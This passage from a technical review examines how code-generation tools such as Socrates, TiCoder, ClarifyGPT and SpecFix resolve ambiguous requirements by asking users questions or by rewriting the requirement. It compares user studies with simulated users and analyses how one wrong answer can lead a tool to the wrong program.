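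2. **Choose one condition.** Socrates counts the pairs that a condition separates and subtracts a penalty for each part of the condition, which favours short ones. The first condition separates 21 of the 45 pairs in the pool, and the second separates 31. The second wins unless the penalty for its extra parts is worth more than ten pairs.
3. **Group the programs.** Socrates works out what each program returns under the condition. If this gives more groups than the three or four options it allows, it merges groups, keeping them similar in size.
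4. **Write the options.** For each group, it finds the shortest set of facts that holds for every program in the group and for none outside it. On [x, y, x], A returns [y], B returns [x, y] and C returns [y, x]. "The result has one element", "the result starts with x" and "the result ends with x" would be enough.
5. **Ask and repeat.** GPT-4o translates the logic into ordinary language. Socrates then removes every program that doesn't fit the user's choice, and continues until the remaining programs are equivalent.

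To balance the groups, Socrates looks at the worst case. It scores a question by the share of programs that the least helpful answer would remove,

1 − max |Hᵢ| / |H|,

where H is the set of candidate programs and Hᵢ the programs that fit option i. The three-option question scores 0.5, and so does the yes-or-no test against [1, 2]. Expected information gain rates the three-option question higher, at 1.49 bits compared with 1, because it also credits the answers that remove more than half of the pool.

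The short options in step 4 are easy to read, but they can confuse a user who wants a program that isn't in the pool. Someone who wants to remove only consecutive repeats expects [x, y, x], which both starts and ends with x. Two options are then true, because the options exclude each other only for the candidate programs, and choosing either one leads to the wrong program. Printing the three complete results with a "none of these" option would expose the problem.

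The questions are also less general than a rule stated in words. In one of Barnaby and colleagues' examples, three programs add two columns of a table. One of them first removes rows with a negative value in the first column, and another first removes rows with a zero there. Socrates describes a table with two rows whose first values are −1 and 0, and asks which rows remain. A user who answers that only the second row remains hasn't said that all rows with negative values should be removed, since a program that removes only rows with −1 would fit the answer equally well. Socrates can infer the general rule only because no other program in the pool fits the answer.

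### Picking a behaviour or labelling an input

Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with earlier systems that use what they call labelling, showing the user one input at a time and asking for the correct output. They used 157 tasks: 80 on tables, 15 on nested JSON data, 37 on image editing and 25 on image search. Each run started from two examples and a set of programs that fitted them, and a simulated user answered every question correctly.

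Socrates found the intended program every time. On tables and JSON, the labelling systems SampleSy and LearnSy succeeded on 77.5% and 76.2% of tasks. On the image tasks, a third system, SmartLabel, succeeded on 85.5%.

The multiple-choice format probably didn't produce this advantage. The labelling systems chose their questions from a fixed set of inputs, an average of 75 for the table tasks, and stopped when the remaining programs agreed on that set. The program they returned could still be wrong on other inputs. Socrates looked for differences across all possible inputs, up to a limit on how many times a loop runs. The solver-based method of Jha and colleagues also stops only when no input distinguishes the remaining programs, even though it asks for the output for one input at a time instead of offering choices. Barnaby and colleagues also made sure that the starting set always included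 the intended program. They prove that Socrates' algorithm finds that program under this condition if every answer is correct, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software's practical shortcuts didn't prevent it from doing so.

In a user study, eighteen computer science students each worked on three of the four kinds of task, once with Socrates and once with a labelling system. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the labelling questions. Guessing can't explain the difference, because even if students picked one of three options at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they would have known about 83% of the answers. The average times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds. The difference in time was statistically significant only on tables, where multiple choice was 38 seconds faster, probably because the students didn't have to type out whole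 tables.

The advantage is larger when the output is harder to produce. It was 7 points on tables and more than 34 on image search, because labelling a photograph means finding every relevant person or object in it. For a function that returns a short list, the advantage may be small.

One wrong answer can permanently rule out the intended program, so the number of questions also matters. The last two columns below estimate how often a user would answer every question in a task correctly, based on the students' accuracy and the average number of questions in the simulated runs. The estimates assume that errors are independent. The labelling figures are for SampleSy on tables and JSON, and for SmartLabel on images.

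| Task | Correct answers, choice / labelling (%) | Questions, choice / labelling | All correct, choice (%) | All correct, labelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8 / 86.7 | 4.4 / 5.1 | 75 | 48 |
| JSON | 77.8 / 54.1 | 5.6 / 2.6 | 25 | 20 |
| Image editing | 88.2 / 57.9 | 4.1 / 3.7 | 60 | 13 |
| Image search | 92.3 / 57.8 | 4.0 / 4.5 | 73 | 8 |

Multiple choice still does better on every kind of task, but with answers like these Socrates would fall far short of its perfect score. On JSON the advantage nearly disappears, because Socrates asks twice as many questions. These estimates are rough because the students worked on only a few tasks of each kind, but they suggest that Socrates should allow for mistakes, for example by confirming the final program on one more input.

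Barnaby and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system. When Socrates used any condition that separated two programs, instead of searching for the best one, the conditions became a third shorter but the number of questions doubled. The researchers treat this as a loss. Shorter questions might be easier to answer correctly, but the students saw only the full version, so the study did not test this.

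Using Socrates for another kind of program takes considerable preparation, because somebody has to supply a program generator, a way to analyse what each program does, and a starting list of simple facts about inputs and outputs. The analysis is hardest for general Python, where the solver can't handle loops and outside libraries. GPT-4o's translation of the logical statements is also unchecked. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the statements are simple, but a mistranslated option could lead a user with a clear intention to remove the right program.

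For ordinary Python functions, a tool could have a model propose the condition and the options. The tool could then generate inputs that meet the condition, run every candidate program on them, and check that each program fits exactly one option. This would give only evidence from a sample of inputs, whereas Socrates gives a proof. It should still catch most questions that don't separate the programs, and the user would only have to pick an option.

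## Whether users can answer, and what simulated users hide

Every method so far relies on the user to answer correctly. The students who tried Socrates got about one question in nine wrong, even though the questions were multiple-choice. TiCoder and ClarifyGPT have also been tested with people, but the trials were small and used models that are now old. Most of the published gains were measured with simulated users, which rarely make mistakes and don't get tired.

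### TiCoder's study of 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues asked 15 Python programmers to judge code written by GPT-3.5. Nine were academics and six worked in industry, although Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers. Each participant had three tasks, with up to 15 minutes for each:

- check whether a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore
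- find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0
- find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers

Each task came with five programs, one of which was correct. Participants had to say whether any program was correct and, if so, which one.

Participants used a different assistant for each task. The first showed all five programs. The second used TiCoder's pass/fail format with two tests. The third hid the expected outputs of the same tests and asked participants to supply them. Correct answers left three or four of the five programs.

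| Assistant | Attempts | Judged correctly | Mean time (seconds) | Cognitive load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 15 | 6 (40%) | 328 | 45.5 |
| Accept or reject tests | 13 | 11 (84%) | 284 | 28.0 |
| Supply outputs | 17 | 11 (64%) | 254 | 29.5 |

(The counts are inferred. The design called for 15 attempts with each assistant, but the printed averages fit 13 and 17 for the last two.)

Accepting or rejecting tests improved judgement significantly (p = 0.001), but supplying outputs did not. Cognitive load, which combines participants' own ratings of factors such as effort and stress, fell with both formats (p = 0.007 and p = 0.012). Time did not differ significantly, so answering two questions didn't noticeably slow people down.

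It isn't clear what caused the improvement. Participants with tests had fewer programs to inspect and two concrete examples to think with. One participant without tests struggled to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example. A fourth assistant that showed the tests but kept all five programs would have separated the two explanations.

The study also provides little evidence about ambiguity. The original MBPP requirement for the first task is to check whether a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which doesn't specify how many sequences there may be. Fakhoury and colleagues gave participants a clearer version that specified two, so that they would know exactly what to look for. The study therefore measured how well people check code against a known intention.

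#### Mistakes in judging tests

Even when they knew what the code was meant to do, some participants gave wrong outputs. For the missing-number task, the list [1, 2, 4, 6] should give 0, because the search starts from 0. Everyone who saw a test with that output accepted it. When the assistant hid the output, half of the participants answered 3, the first gap inside the list. In the underscore task, one participant in five thought that "Hello_world" should pass, despite its capital letter. The reported rates imply that wrong outputs like these account for four of the six failed attempts with the third assistant.

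Fakhoury and colleagues report no comparable mistakes in the pass/fail format. But in the missing-number task, the test that participants accepted already contained the right answer, which may have reminded them to count from 0. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might also have accepted a test with 3 as the answer. If a user tends to accept whatever output the tool proposes, the user's answer partly reflects the model's reading of the requirement, which the question was supposed to check.

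### ClarifyGPT's ten participants

Mu and colleagues recruited five students, two senior researchers and three industry developers to answer ClarifyGPT's questions in words. Three people answered the questions for each of the 140 flagged requirements in MBPP-sanitized. With their answers, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, so it solved about 42 more of the 427 problems. On MBPP-ET, which has the same requirements but about 100 tests for each, pass@1 rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

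The participants didn't write the requirements or have their own use for the programs. They worked out the answers from the benchmark's unit tests, which were printed in the questionnaire. The result shows that experienced programmers can infer the intended behavior from a few examples and explain it in words. A real user has no such examples, and may not have decided what the program should do in the case being asked about.

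Those unit tests also helped determine the score, so an answer that repeated an expected output would have helped GPT-4 pass the test it came from. Such answers don't seem to explain the whole gain, because the gain on MBPP-ET was almost as large (8.7 points compared with 9.8) and the participants hadn't seen most of the tests there.

### People and a newer model

In a more recent study, *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of TiCoder and ClarifyGPT with GPT-5.4 and compared them to two other tools, PInG and VLP. In PInG, the user corrects comments on the code. VLP, the researchers' own tool, translates a program into a restricted form of English, highlights the lines that may not match the request, and asks the user about them.

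Eight people took part, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each worked on eight tasks, using each tool for two of them. Every combination of tool and task had one experienced and one inexperienced user, for 16 attempts per tool.

Participants rated VLP highest for finding problems and understanding the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks. Using VLP with GPT-5.4, they had a lower pass rate than simulated users with the same model, but a higher one than simulated users with the weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, the researchers sampled the participants' tasks from those that the initial code had failed, while the simulated users worked through the full benchmarks. This selection also means that the study can't show how often a user's wrong answer breaks a program that was already correct.

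### Where simulated users get their answers

TiCoder uses the reference solution as its simulated user, so the answers about tests always agree with the benchmark. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore describe their simulated results as an upper bound on what TiCoder could achieve with real users.

Simulating a user's answers to questions in words takes a language model that is given the user's intention. Mu and colleagues gave their simulator the original requirement, ClarifyGPT's questions and the ground-truth tests with their expected outputs. The prompt also contained a few examples of requirements, tests, questions and answers. The simulator therefore had the tests that would be used to score the final program, though not the reference solution.

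With these answers, GPT-4's average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%. (These figures are from the 2023 version of the paper. The final version adds a fifth benchmark.) The four benchmarks contain only two sets of problems, each scored once with its original tests and once with an extended set:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone (%) | Simulated answers (%) | Human answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
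| HumanEval | 78.86 | 87.80 | – |
| HumanEval-ET | 70.73 | 78.05 | – |
| MBPP-sanitized | 70.96 | 78.69 | 80.80 |
| MBPP-ET | 51.52 | 58.47 | 60.19 |

On the two MBPP benchmarks, the simulated answers scored about two points lower than the human ones. Mu and colleagues conclude that their simulator is a good substitute for people. But both the simulator and the people could see the tests, unlike a user who has only the request, so the comparison shows only that a model can extract answers from tests about as well as a programmer can.

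Other simulators have access to even more information. Yuan and colleagues give theirs the benchmark's prompt and the reference implementation. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for larger software projects, the simulator answers from a detailed requirement document that people have checked.

#### Leakage of the answer

A simulator that knows so much can reveal more than it was asked for. Suppose a tool asks whether "remove duplicate occurrences" means keeping one copy of each value, and the simulated user wants that. A person might answer, "Yes, the first one." The simulator might answer, "Yes, the first one, so [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and an empty list stays empty," which also supplies an expected output and settles an edge case the tool never asked about.

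Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their simulator to answer only the question and not to volunteer corrections. This limits how much it reveals, but its answers still come from the reference code, which can contain decisions that no user would have made. In one of their tasks, the program must delete certain JavaScript files and record their names in a log file. The benchmark also requires the program to use Python's `logging` module, which the request doesn't mention. VLP didn't detect this requirement. If a tool asked about it, a simulator with the reference code could reply that the module is required, whereas most people would presumably say they didn't mind.

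#### How closely simulators resemble people

Yuan and colleagues had three people rate the correctness of human and simulated answers from 0 to 2. They measured the gap between the simulated answer's rating and the average rating of the human answers for each question, then converted the average gap to a consistency score between 0 and 1. With ClarifyGPT, the simulator's consistency with the participants was 0.80, compared with 0.64 among the participants themselves.

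The comparison favours the simulator. If one participant's answer gets 2 and the other's gets 0, their consistency with each other is 0. The simulator is compared with their average, 1, so it scores at least 0.5 whatever rating its answer gets. The measure also compares only the ratings, not the content of the answers, so two answers that are misleading in opposite directions count as consistent. The 0.64 is more informative on its own, because it means that two people's answers to the same question differed by about 0.7 points on average on the 0-to-2 scale, so at least some of the answers must have been poor. Yuan and colleagues left TiCoder out of this analysis because its users only accept or reject tests, so there is no estimate of how often those judgements were wrong.

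*SWE-Together* (2026) tested whether people can tell simulated users from real ones. Four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. Simulated users can therefore sound like people, but that doesn't show that they are wrong as often as people. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reviewers found 4 wrong answers among 312 from a simulated user. This 1.3% error rate is far below the rates in the user studies.

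The largest comparison of simulated users with people comes from outside programming. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information up front and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks from the same benchmark varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. That is more than ClarifyGPT's gain with GPT-4 and simulated users, although the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

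*Don't Guess, Just Ask* tries to make its simulator less cooperative by giving it one of three personas: an expert who quibbles over details, someone who makes vague requests, or someone who changes their mind. The personas come from a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents, about 80% of which fit one of the three types. The personas make the simulator's manner more realistic, but it can still consult the full requirement document when it answers.

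Simulated users also hide how much effort it takes to answer questions. With GPT-5.4, VLP asked an average of 8.8 questions per task on BigCodeBench and 86 per task on a set of finance tasks. A simulated user answers the 86th question as carefully as the first, which few people would do.

### Learning the intent or getting help

The gains from simulated answers come partly from learning which reading the user wants and partly from getting a correct example, which helps even when the task is clear but difficult.

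ClarifyGPT's results suggest that the second effect is substantial. Simulated answers removed 42% of GPT-4's failures on HumanEval and 27% on MBPP-sanitized. If the answers mainly resolved ambiguity, MBPP should have benefited more, because its requirements average about 15 words, while HumanEval's average 68 and usually include sample outputs. HumanEval also has more tests per problem (7.8 compared with 3.1), which gave the simulator more expected outputs to draw on.

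Yuan and colleagues' bug study gives a rough idea of how many failures users could fix by clarifying their intent. They examined about 200 bugs each from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on the hard part of BigCodeBench. By their figures, missing details in the request caused somewhat under 40% of the bugs. The rest included skipped steps, wrong operations and misused library functions. A simulated user that can see the reference code could help with many of those too.

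One control would be to run the same procedure on an ambiguous and a clear version of each task. The clear version leaves no intention to discover, so any gain on it must come from extra help. Subtracting that gain from the gain on the ambiguous version estimates how much learning the intention contributed. Orchid already has suitable pairs of requirements.

An easier control is to give the model a correct example that fits every reading. In the worked example, f([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3] shows the format of the output without favouring A, B or C. If this raised pass@1 as much as an answer about [1, 2, 1], the improvement would have little to do with ambiguity.

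Neither Mu and colleagues nor Fakhoury and colleagues ran either control. The nearest result is an experiment in which Fakhoury and colleagues put the benchmark's own tests directly into GPT-4-32k's prompt:

| Condition | MBPP, pass@1 (%) | HumanEval, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 67.13 | 60.72 |
| One benchmark test in the prompt | 78.26 | 65.25 |
| All benchmark tests in the prompt | 80.88 | 70.39 |
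| TiCoder, one accepted or rejected test | 81.56 | 76.10 |

On MBPP, one correct test not chosen to separate programs added 11 points, compared with 14 for TiCoder's question. On HumanEval, it added less than 5, compared with 15. The MBPP result is consistent with correct examples helping regardless of ambiguity, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a benchmark test may happen to separate two readings of the requirements. TiCoder also has an advantage unrelated to the user, because it filters and ranks 100 programs while the prompted model writes one.

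ClarifyCodeBench handles the problem better because its prepared answers contain only the deleted details, so a model's score with the complete text should be the upper limit. A score well above that would mean the simulator's answers had supplied more than the missing requirement. ClarifyGPT started from the original benchmark text, so its results have no such limit.

### What one wrong answer does

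TiCoder permanently removes every program that conflicts with an answer. In the pool of ten, three programs implement A (drop repeated values), five implement B (keep the first copy) and two implement C (keep the last copy). Suppose TiCoder asks a user who wants B whether f([1, 2, 1]) should return [1, 2], and the user says no by mistake. TiCoder then removes all five B programs. The user correctly rejects [2], which removes the A programs and leaves the two C programs. These agree with each other, so TiCoder has no more questions and returns a C program, which is wrong.

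A final confirmation would expose this mistake. If the tool asks whether the result should be [2, 1], the user says no, which empties the pool and shows that either an answer was wrong or the pool never contained the intended program. A mistaken yes is harder to notice. If a user who wants A accepts [1, 2], only B programs remain, and the user may repeat the mistake when the tool asks the same question again as confirmation.

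Suppose that users answer wrongly one time in ten and that the shares in the pool are the right probabilities. A user who wants B has to answer one question correctly, and a user who wants A or C has to answer two. The chance of getting the intended reading is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.855.

If users answer each question correctly 90% of the time, the intended program would still be a candidate after five questions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Simulating a user who never makes mistakes hides this risk, so extra questions appear to have no downside.

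A gentler method lowers the weight of conflicting programs without removing them. Let ε be the assumed error rate. After each answer, the tool multiplies a program's weight by 1 − ε if the program fits the answer and by ε if it doesn't, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule for a user who errs at random. With ε = 0.1, the same mistake has these effects:

| Answer about f([1, 2, 1]) | Programs left by hard pruning | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
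|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 A, 5 B, 2 C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "No" to [1, 2] (mistaken) | 3 A, 2 C | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| "No" to [2] | 2 C | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| "No" to [2, 1] | none | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "Yes" to [1, 2] | none | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

After three rejections, each reading has conflicted with one answer, so the weights return to their starting values. The tool can ask about [1, 2] again, and a correct answer raises B's weight to 90%. Choosing the test that divides the weights most evenly at each step produces this sequence.

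The weighted method requires careful users to answer more questions. After a correct yes to the first question, hard pruning needs no further answers, but the weighted method gives B a probability of only 90%. A second yes raises that to about 99% if the two answers are independent.

That condition may not hold. Half of the participants who had to supply an output for [1, 2, 4, 6] gave the same wrong answer, 3, probably because they had overlooked the same words in the task. If they had been asked again, they would have given the same answer, and the weighted method would have given more weight to the wrong program. A second question should therefore approach the point differently, for example by asking in words whether 0 counts as missing.

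The assumed error rate also has to suit the question. Participants in TiCoder's study supplied 34 outputs with four reported mistakes, an error rate of about 12%. The students who labelled images in the Socrates study were wrong more than 40% of the time, and at a 50% error rate a yes-or-no answer carries no information. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip questions they are unsure about. Skipping a question leaves the weights unchanged, while a wrong guess can remove every correct program from a hard-pruned pool.

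## Building the answer into the program

Once the user has confirmed that f([1, 2, 1]) should return [1, 2], the tool has to make the code follow that decision. It can discard the candidate programs that fail the test. It can add the test to the prompt and have the model write new programs. Or it can rewrite the requirement to specify reading B (keep the first copy of each value) and exclude A (drop every repeated value) and C (keep the last copy).

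### Pruning, regenerating and rewriting

Pruning needs no further model calls. The tool runs the approved test on the pool of ten programs, deletes the three that return [2] and the two that return [2, 1], and delivers one of the five B programs. That program is certain to pass because the tool has already tested it. But pruning can only choose among programs the model has already written, so if all ten had followed A, none would be left.

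Regenerating can produce behaviour that the first pool lacked. The tool adds the user's answer to the prompt, either as the test f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2] or in words, and samples again. A model that wrote only A programs before may now write a B program. The model can still write a program that fails the test, but if the tool runs the test on the new programs and discards the failures, as Kobalczyk and colleagues' method does, it gets the same guarantee as pruning.

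Rewriting replaces "remove duplicate occurrences" with something like "keep the first occurrence of each value and remove the later ones". This doesn't guarantee correct code either, and the new sentence could be wrong, because the user approved one output and not a rule. But the user can read the rule the tool inferred and correct it, and another model or programmer can use the new text later.

A tool can combine all three, but whether this is necessary depends largely on how well models infer a rule from a test in the prompt.

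### Whether models follow the tests they see

Adding tests to a prompt often raises pass@1, but the model may not have adopted the behaviour in the tests. Tests can also help by showing the input format or by cueing a familiar solution. To separate these effects, Liang, Gan and colleagues wrote 20 short descriptions that each allow two rules (*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, 2026). For "Remove duplicates from a list", rule 1 keeps the values in order of first occurrence and rule 2 returns them in ascending order. For another description, the two rules are readings B and A of the worked example.

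The model saw each description with three example inputs on which the rules disagree. One prompt gave the outputs for rule 1, and a second prompt gave the same inputs with the outputs for rule 2. For [3, 1, 3, 2], these are [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3]. A program counted as following a rule only if it was right on 30 new inputs where the rules differ and on up to ten where they agree. Each description had six sets of inputs, which made 120 pairs of prompts, and every model went through them three times. As a control, Liang and colleagues also stated each rule in words. The table gives the results in percent:

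| Model | Rule 2, description only | Rule 1, from tests | Rule 2, from tests | Rule 1, from words | Rule 2, from words | Both rules, from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.0 | 73.9 | 21.1 | 84.4 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 65.3 | 31.7 | 68.9 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.8 | 88.1 | 32.5 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0 | 92.5 | 66.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.6 |
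| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.7 | 95.6 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.8 |

The models mostly wrote rule 1 programs even without tests, so following rule 1 is little evidence that the tests had an effect. Qwen3.8-27B followed rule 2, the harder case, 14.7% of the time from the description alone, 21.1% when the prompt also included the test inputs, and 70.3% when it included the expected outputs too. The expected outputs clearly changed what it wrote. But it followed rule 2 every time when the prompt stated the rule in words, so it was able to write the right program in the roughly 30% of cases where it failed with the expected outputs.

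Running the tests in the prompt would catch many of these failures. Given tests for rule 2, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still wrote a rule 1 program 65% of the time. Such a program should fail all three tests in its prompt, because the rules give different outputs on every input shown. Running them would have exposed more than four fifths of that model's failures on rule 2. Liang and colleagues give this figure only for Qwen2.5, so it isn't clear how often the stronger models passed the visible tests and failed only on new inputs.

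Results also varied widely between descriptions. Qwen3.8-27B followed both rules on every attempt for nine of the 20 descriptions and never did for three. Its 65.8% average therefore depends heavily on which descriptions the researchers chose, and the 95% interval runs from 47.5% to 83.1%. All five models are open and have at most 27 billion parameters, and Liang and colleagues turned off thinking mode where it was available. A larger model that reasons first, or an agent that runs the tests and revises its code, would probably do better.

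The comparison suggests that a tool should state the rule in words in the prompt and use the test mainly as a check. The stated rule has to be correct, though. Liang and colleagues wrote complete and correct rules, but a tool that has only a user's "yes" to one test must infer the rule or ask the user for it.

A mistaken answer in the prompt can also harm a model more if the model follows tests well. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues added up to three examples to ordinary benchmark tasks. On MBPP+, Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.9% with no examples, 79.5% with correct ones and 47.4% with wrong outputs. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 60.4%, 69.3% and 60.8%, so wrong outputs hardly changed its score from the one with no examples. Most or all of the examples in a prompt were wrong, which is a harsher condition than a single mistake by a user.

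### Passing the test and missing the rule

The program that removes repeats and then sorts the result is one of several that pass the approved test but miss the rule behind it. All four programs below return [1, 2] for [1, 2, 1], but only the first follows reading B:

| Program | [1, 2, 1] | [2, 1, 2] | [1, 8, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy | [1, 2] | [2, 1] | [1, 8] |
| Remove repeats, then sort | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 8] |
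| `list(set(data))` | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [8, 1] |
| Return [1, 2] for [1, 2, 1], otherwise follow A | [1, 2] | [1] | [8] |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the third program for the duplicate-removal description under both sets of tests, and the program follows neither rule. A Python set has no guaranteed order, but in standard Python very small integers tend to come out in ascending order, which makes the program look correct on short examples. The fourth program is contrived.

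If the user also approves f([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 1], the tool can reject all three wrong programs. It could leave this second test out of the prompt and use it only for checking, so that the model can't write code to fit it. As with TiCoder, the hard part is finding such an input.

Tests that catch more faulty programs may not work better in a prompt. Liang and colleagues chose strong and weak sets of three tests for 180 benchmark tasks. The strong sets caught 92.3% of a separate collection of faulty programs and the weak sets caught 62.0%, yet the scores of models given one or the other differed by at most 1.1 points. The result is tentative, because all but four of the 1,236 faulty programs were small artificial edits of a correct solution, and the margins of error allow for a benefit of up to five points. The tasks also weren't chosen for ambiguity. If the result holds more widely, the choice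 of correct tests matters less for the prompt than for the checks the tool runs afterwards.

### Rewriting without the user

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, present SpecFix, a tool that rewrites a requirement without asking anybody. It uses two measures. One is semantic entropy, which is zero when all the sampled programs behave alike. The other is example consistency, the average share of the requirement's own examples that the programs pass. SpecFix works as follows:

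1. The model extracts the examples from the requirement, writes 20 programs and generates test inputs. SpecFix runs the programs and sorts them into semantic clusters.
2. If all the programs behave alike and pass every example, SpecFix leaves the text alone.
3. If at least one cluster passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such cluster and rejects the others.
4. If no cluster does, the model repairs a program from the largest cluster so that it passes the examples. SpecFix selects the repaired program and rejects the original.
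5. The model compares the selected and rejected programs and their outputs, looks for the wording that allowed both, and revises it to fit only the selected behaviour.
6. SpecFix samples programs for the new text, keeps the revision if the measures improve, and repeats the process. In a trial on LiveCodeBench, the gains levelled off after three rounds.

In the worked example, the approved test would become an example in the requirement. Half of the programs in the pool pass it, so example consistency is 0.5. SpecFix would select the B programs, reject the A and C programs, and prompt the model for wording that excludes them.

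In a nearly identical case from Jia and colleagues, a requirement asks for a function that removes all connections that "repeat" from a list of connections between nodes. In its example, [(1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 1)] becomes [(2, 3)], so both copies of a repeated connection should be removed. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy and failed the example. SpecFix repaired a program and added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input" to the requirement, after which every program was correct. As in Liang and colleagues' experiment, the model didn't follow the rule until it was stated in words, even though the example already showed it.

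(As printed, the algorithm keeps a revision only if entropy falls and consistency rises. That would reject this very repair, because 20 programs that behave alike already have zero entropy. The software presumably accepts an improvement in one measure if the other gets no worse.)

Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with four models, all now old, on 717 tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after rewriting:

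| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.8 → 92.0 | 79.4 → 82.1 | 37.5 → 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.4 → 87.7 | 79.2 → 82.3 | 29.4 → 33.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 → 87.6 | 78.2 → 80.6 | 32.3 → 35.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 → 87.6 | 75.8 → 78.5 | 28.6 → 32.6 |

The score rose in all twelve combinations, by 3.7 points on average, slightly less than the 4.09 that Jia and colleagues report. SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions, and they report a relative gain of 30.9% on those, which equals about 11 percentage points. A rewrite took 37 seconds and about 6,800 tokens on average.

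The rewritten descriptions also helped other models, but much less. Jia and colleagues report a relative gain of 10.48%, or between three and four percentage points, when one model used descriptions that another had rewritten. Part of the difference arises because each model rewrote the descriptions that had caused trouble for it in particular. Pass@1 fell in 6 of the 36 cross-model comparisons. On MBPP+, all three other models did worse with the descriptions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten.

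These results don't establish that rewriting beats pruning. SpecFix usually has a program that passes every example before it revises the text, and a tool could deliver that program instead. Jia and colleagues don't report how often that program was correct. Rewriting is worth the extra work only if the revised text remains useful afterwards.

### Agreement and intent

The argument for automatic repair is that many requests already contain enough information to settle their meaning, so asking the user wastes time. Jia and colleagues also criticise the questions that models ask. In one example, ClarifyGPT's method produced five questions about an encoding task, and four made no difference to the programs. They built a version of ClarifyGPT in which a model answers the questions using the requirement's examples, but this hardly changed pass@1. The comparison is fair between automatic methods,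 but it doesn't measure what a real user's answers would have added.

SpecFix can remove disagreement without learning what the user wants. In the worked example, it would choose reading B if it were given no example, because five of the ten programs follow B. The new requirement would then state B explicitly, all later programs would probably agree, and a consistency check would pass. A user who wanted A would be worse off than before, because the disagreement was the only warning of the ambiguity.

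Jia and colleagues' results support much of this objection. When SpecFix used only the examples, it kept about 2.8 points of its 3.7-point gain. When it only reduced entropy, it kept about 1.5 points, and almost none on MBPP+. The examples come from the person who wrote the task, so most of the improvement comes from evidence of intent already in the request.

The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), separates the two effects more directly for three of the models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Entropy fell in about 80% of the rewrites, but pass@1 rose in only 32% and fell in 11%. In some of the others, pass@1 may have had no room to rise. The final version reports that 3.23% of rewrites lowered pass@1. For GPT-4o on MBPP+, that share is 14% by the earlier counts and 7.2% in the final version, although both versions report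 the same scores. The reason for the difference isn't clear.

Most of the harmful rewrites came from close votes, where a correct and an incorrect cluster were about the same size. Jia and colleagues therefore tried a version that asks the user to choose between two programs unless one cluster is clearly the largest. It asked in 10.8% of rewrites and halved the share that lowered pass@1, to 1.58%, though the experiment used the hidden tests in place of a user. This version works well when the programs split evenly, but it doesn't help when nine in ten follow a reading that the user didn't intend.

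Automatically rewriting the requirement seems reasonable when the user's own example shows which reading they meant. If the tool chose a reading only because most of the generated programs followed it, it should show the user the sentence it changed. Reading one sentence takes less effort than answering several questions, and it lets a user who meant something else object.

### What an approved test is worth later

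An approved test stays useful after the tool delivers the program. If a programmer later replaces the function with a faster one that keeps the last copy, the test f([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2] will fail and expose the change. Software teams call this a regression test, and Lahiri counts it among the benefits of TiCoder. The test also records a decision the original request left open, in a form a machine can check.

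Rejected outputs are also worth keeping, but they give less information about what the user wants. In Lahiri's example, a user who wants the shared elements of two lists says that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should not give [2, 2]. Lahiri takes this to mean that the result should have no repeats. But the answer rules out only [2, 2] for those inputs, so a program that returns an empty list would also satisfy it. If the record is meant to last, the tool should follow a "no" with a question about the right output.

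The record should also show who approved each test. A test that a model wrote to match its own program only preserves what the program already does, including any misreading of the requirements. If these tests look the same as the ones the user approved, a later programmer can't tell which behaviour the user chose.

### From tests to fuller specifications

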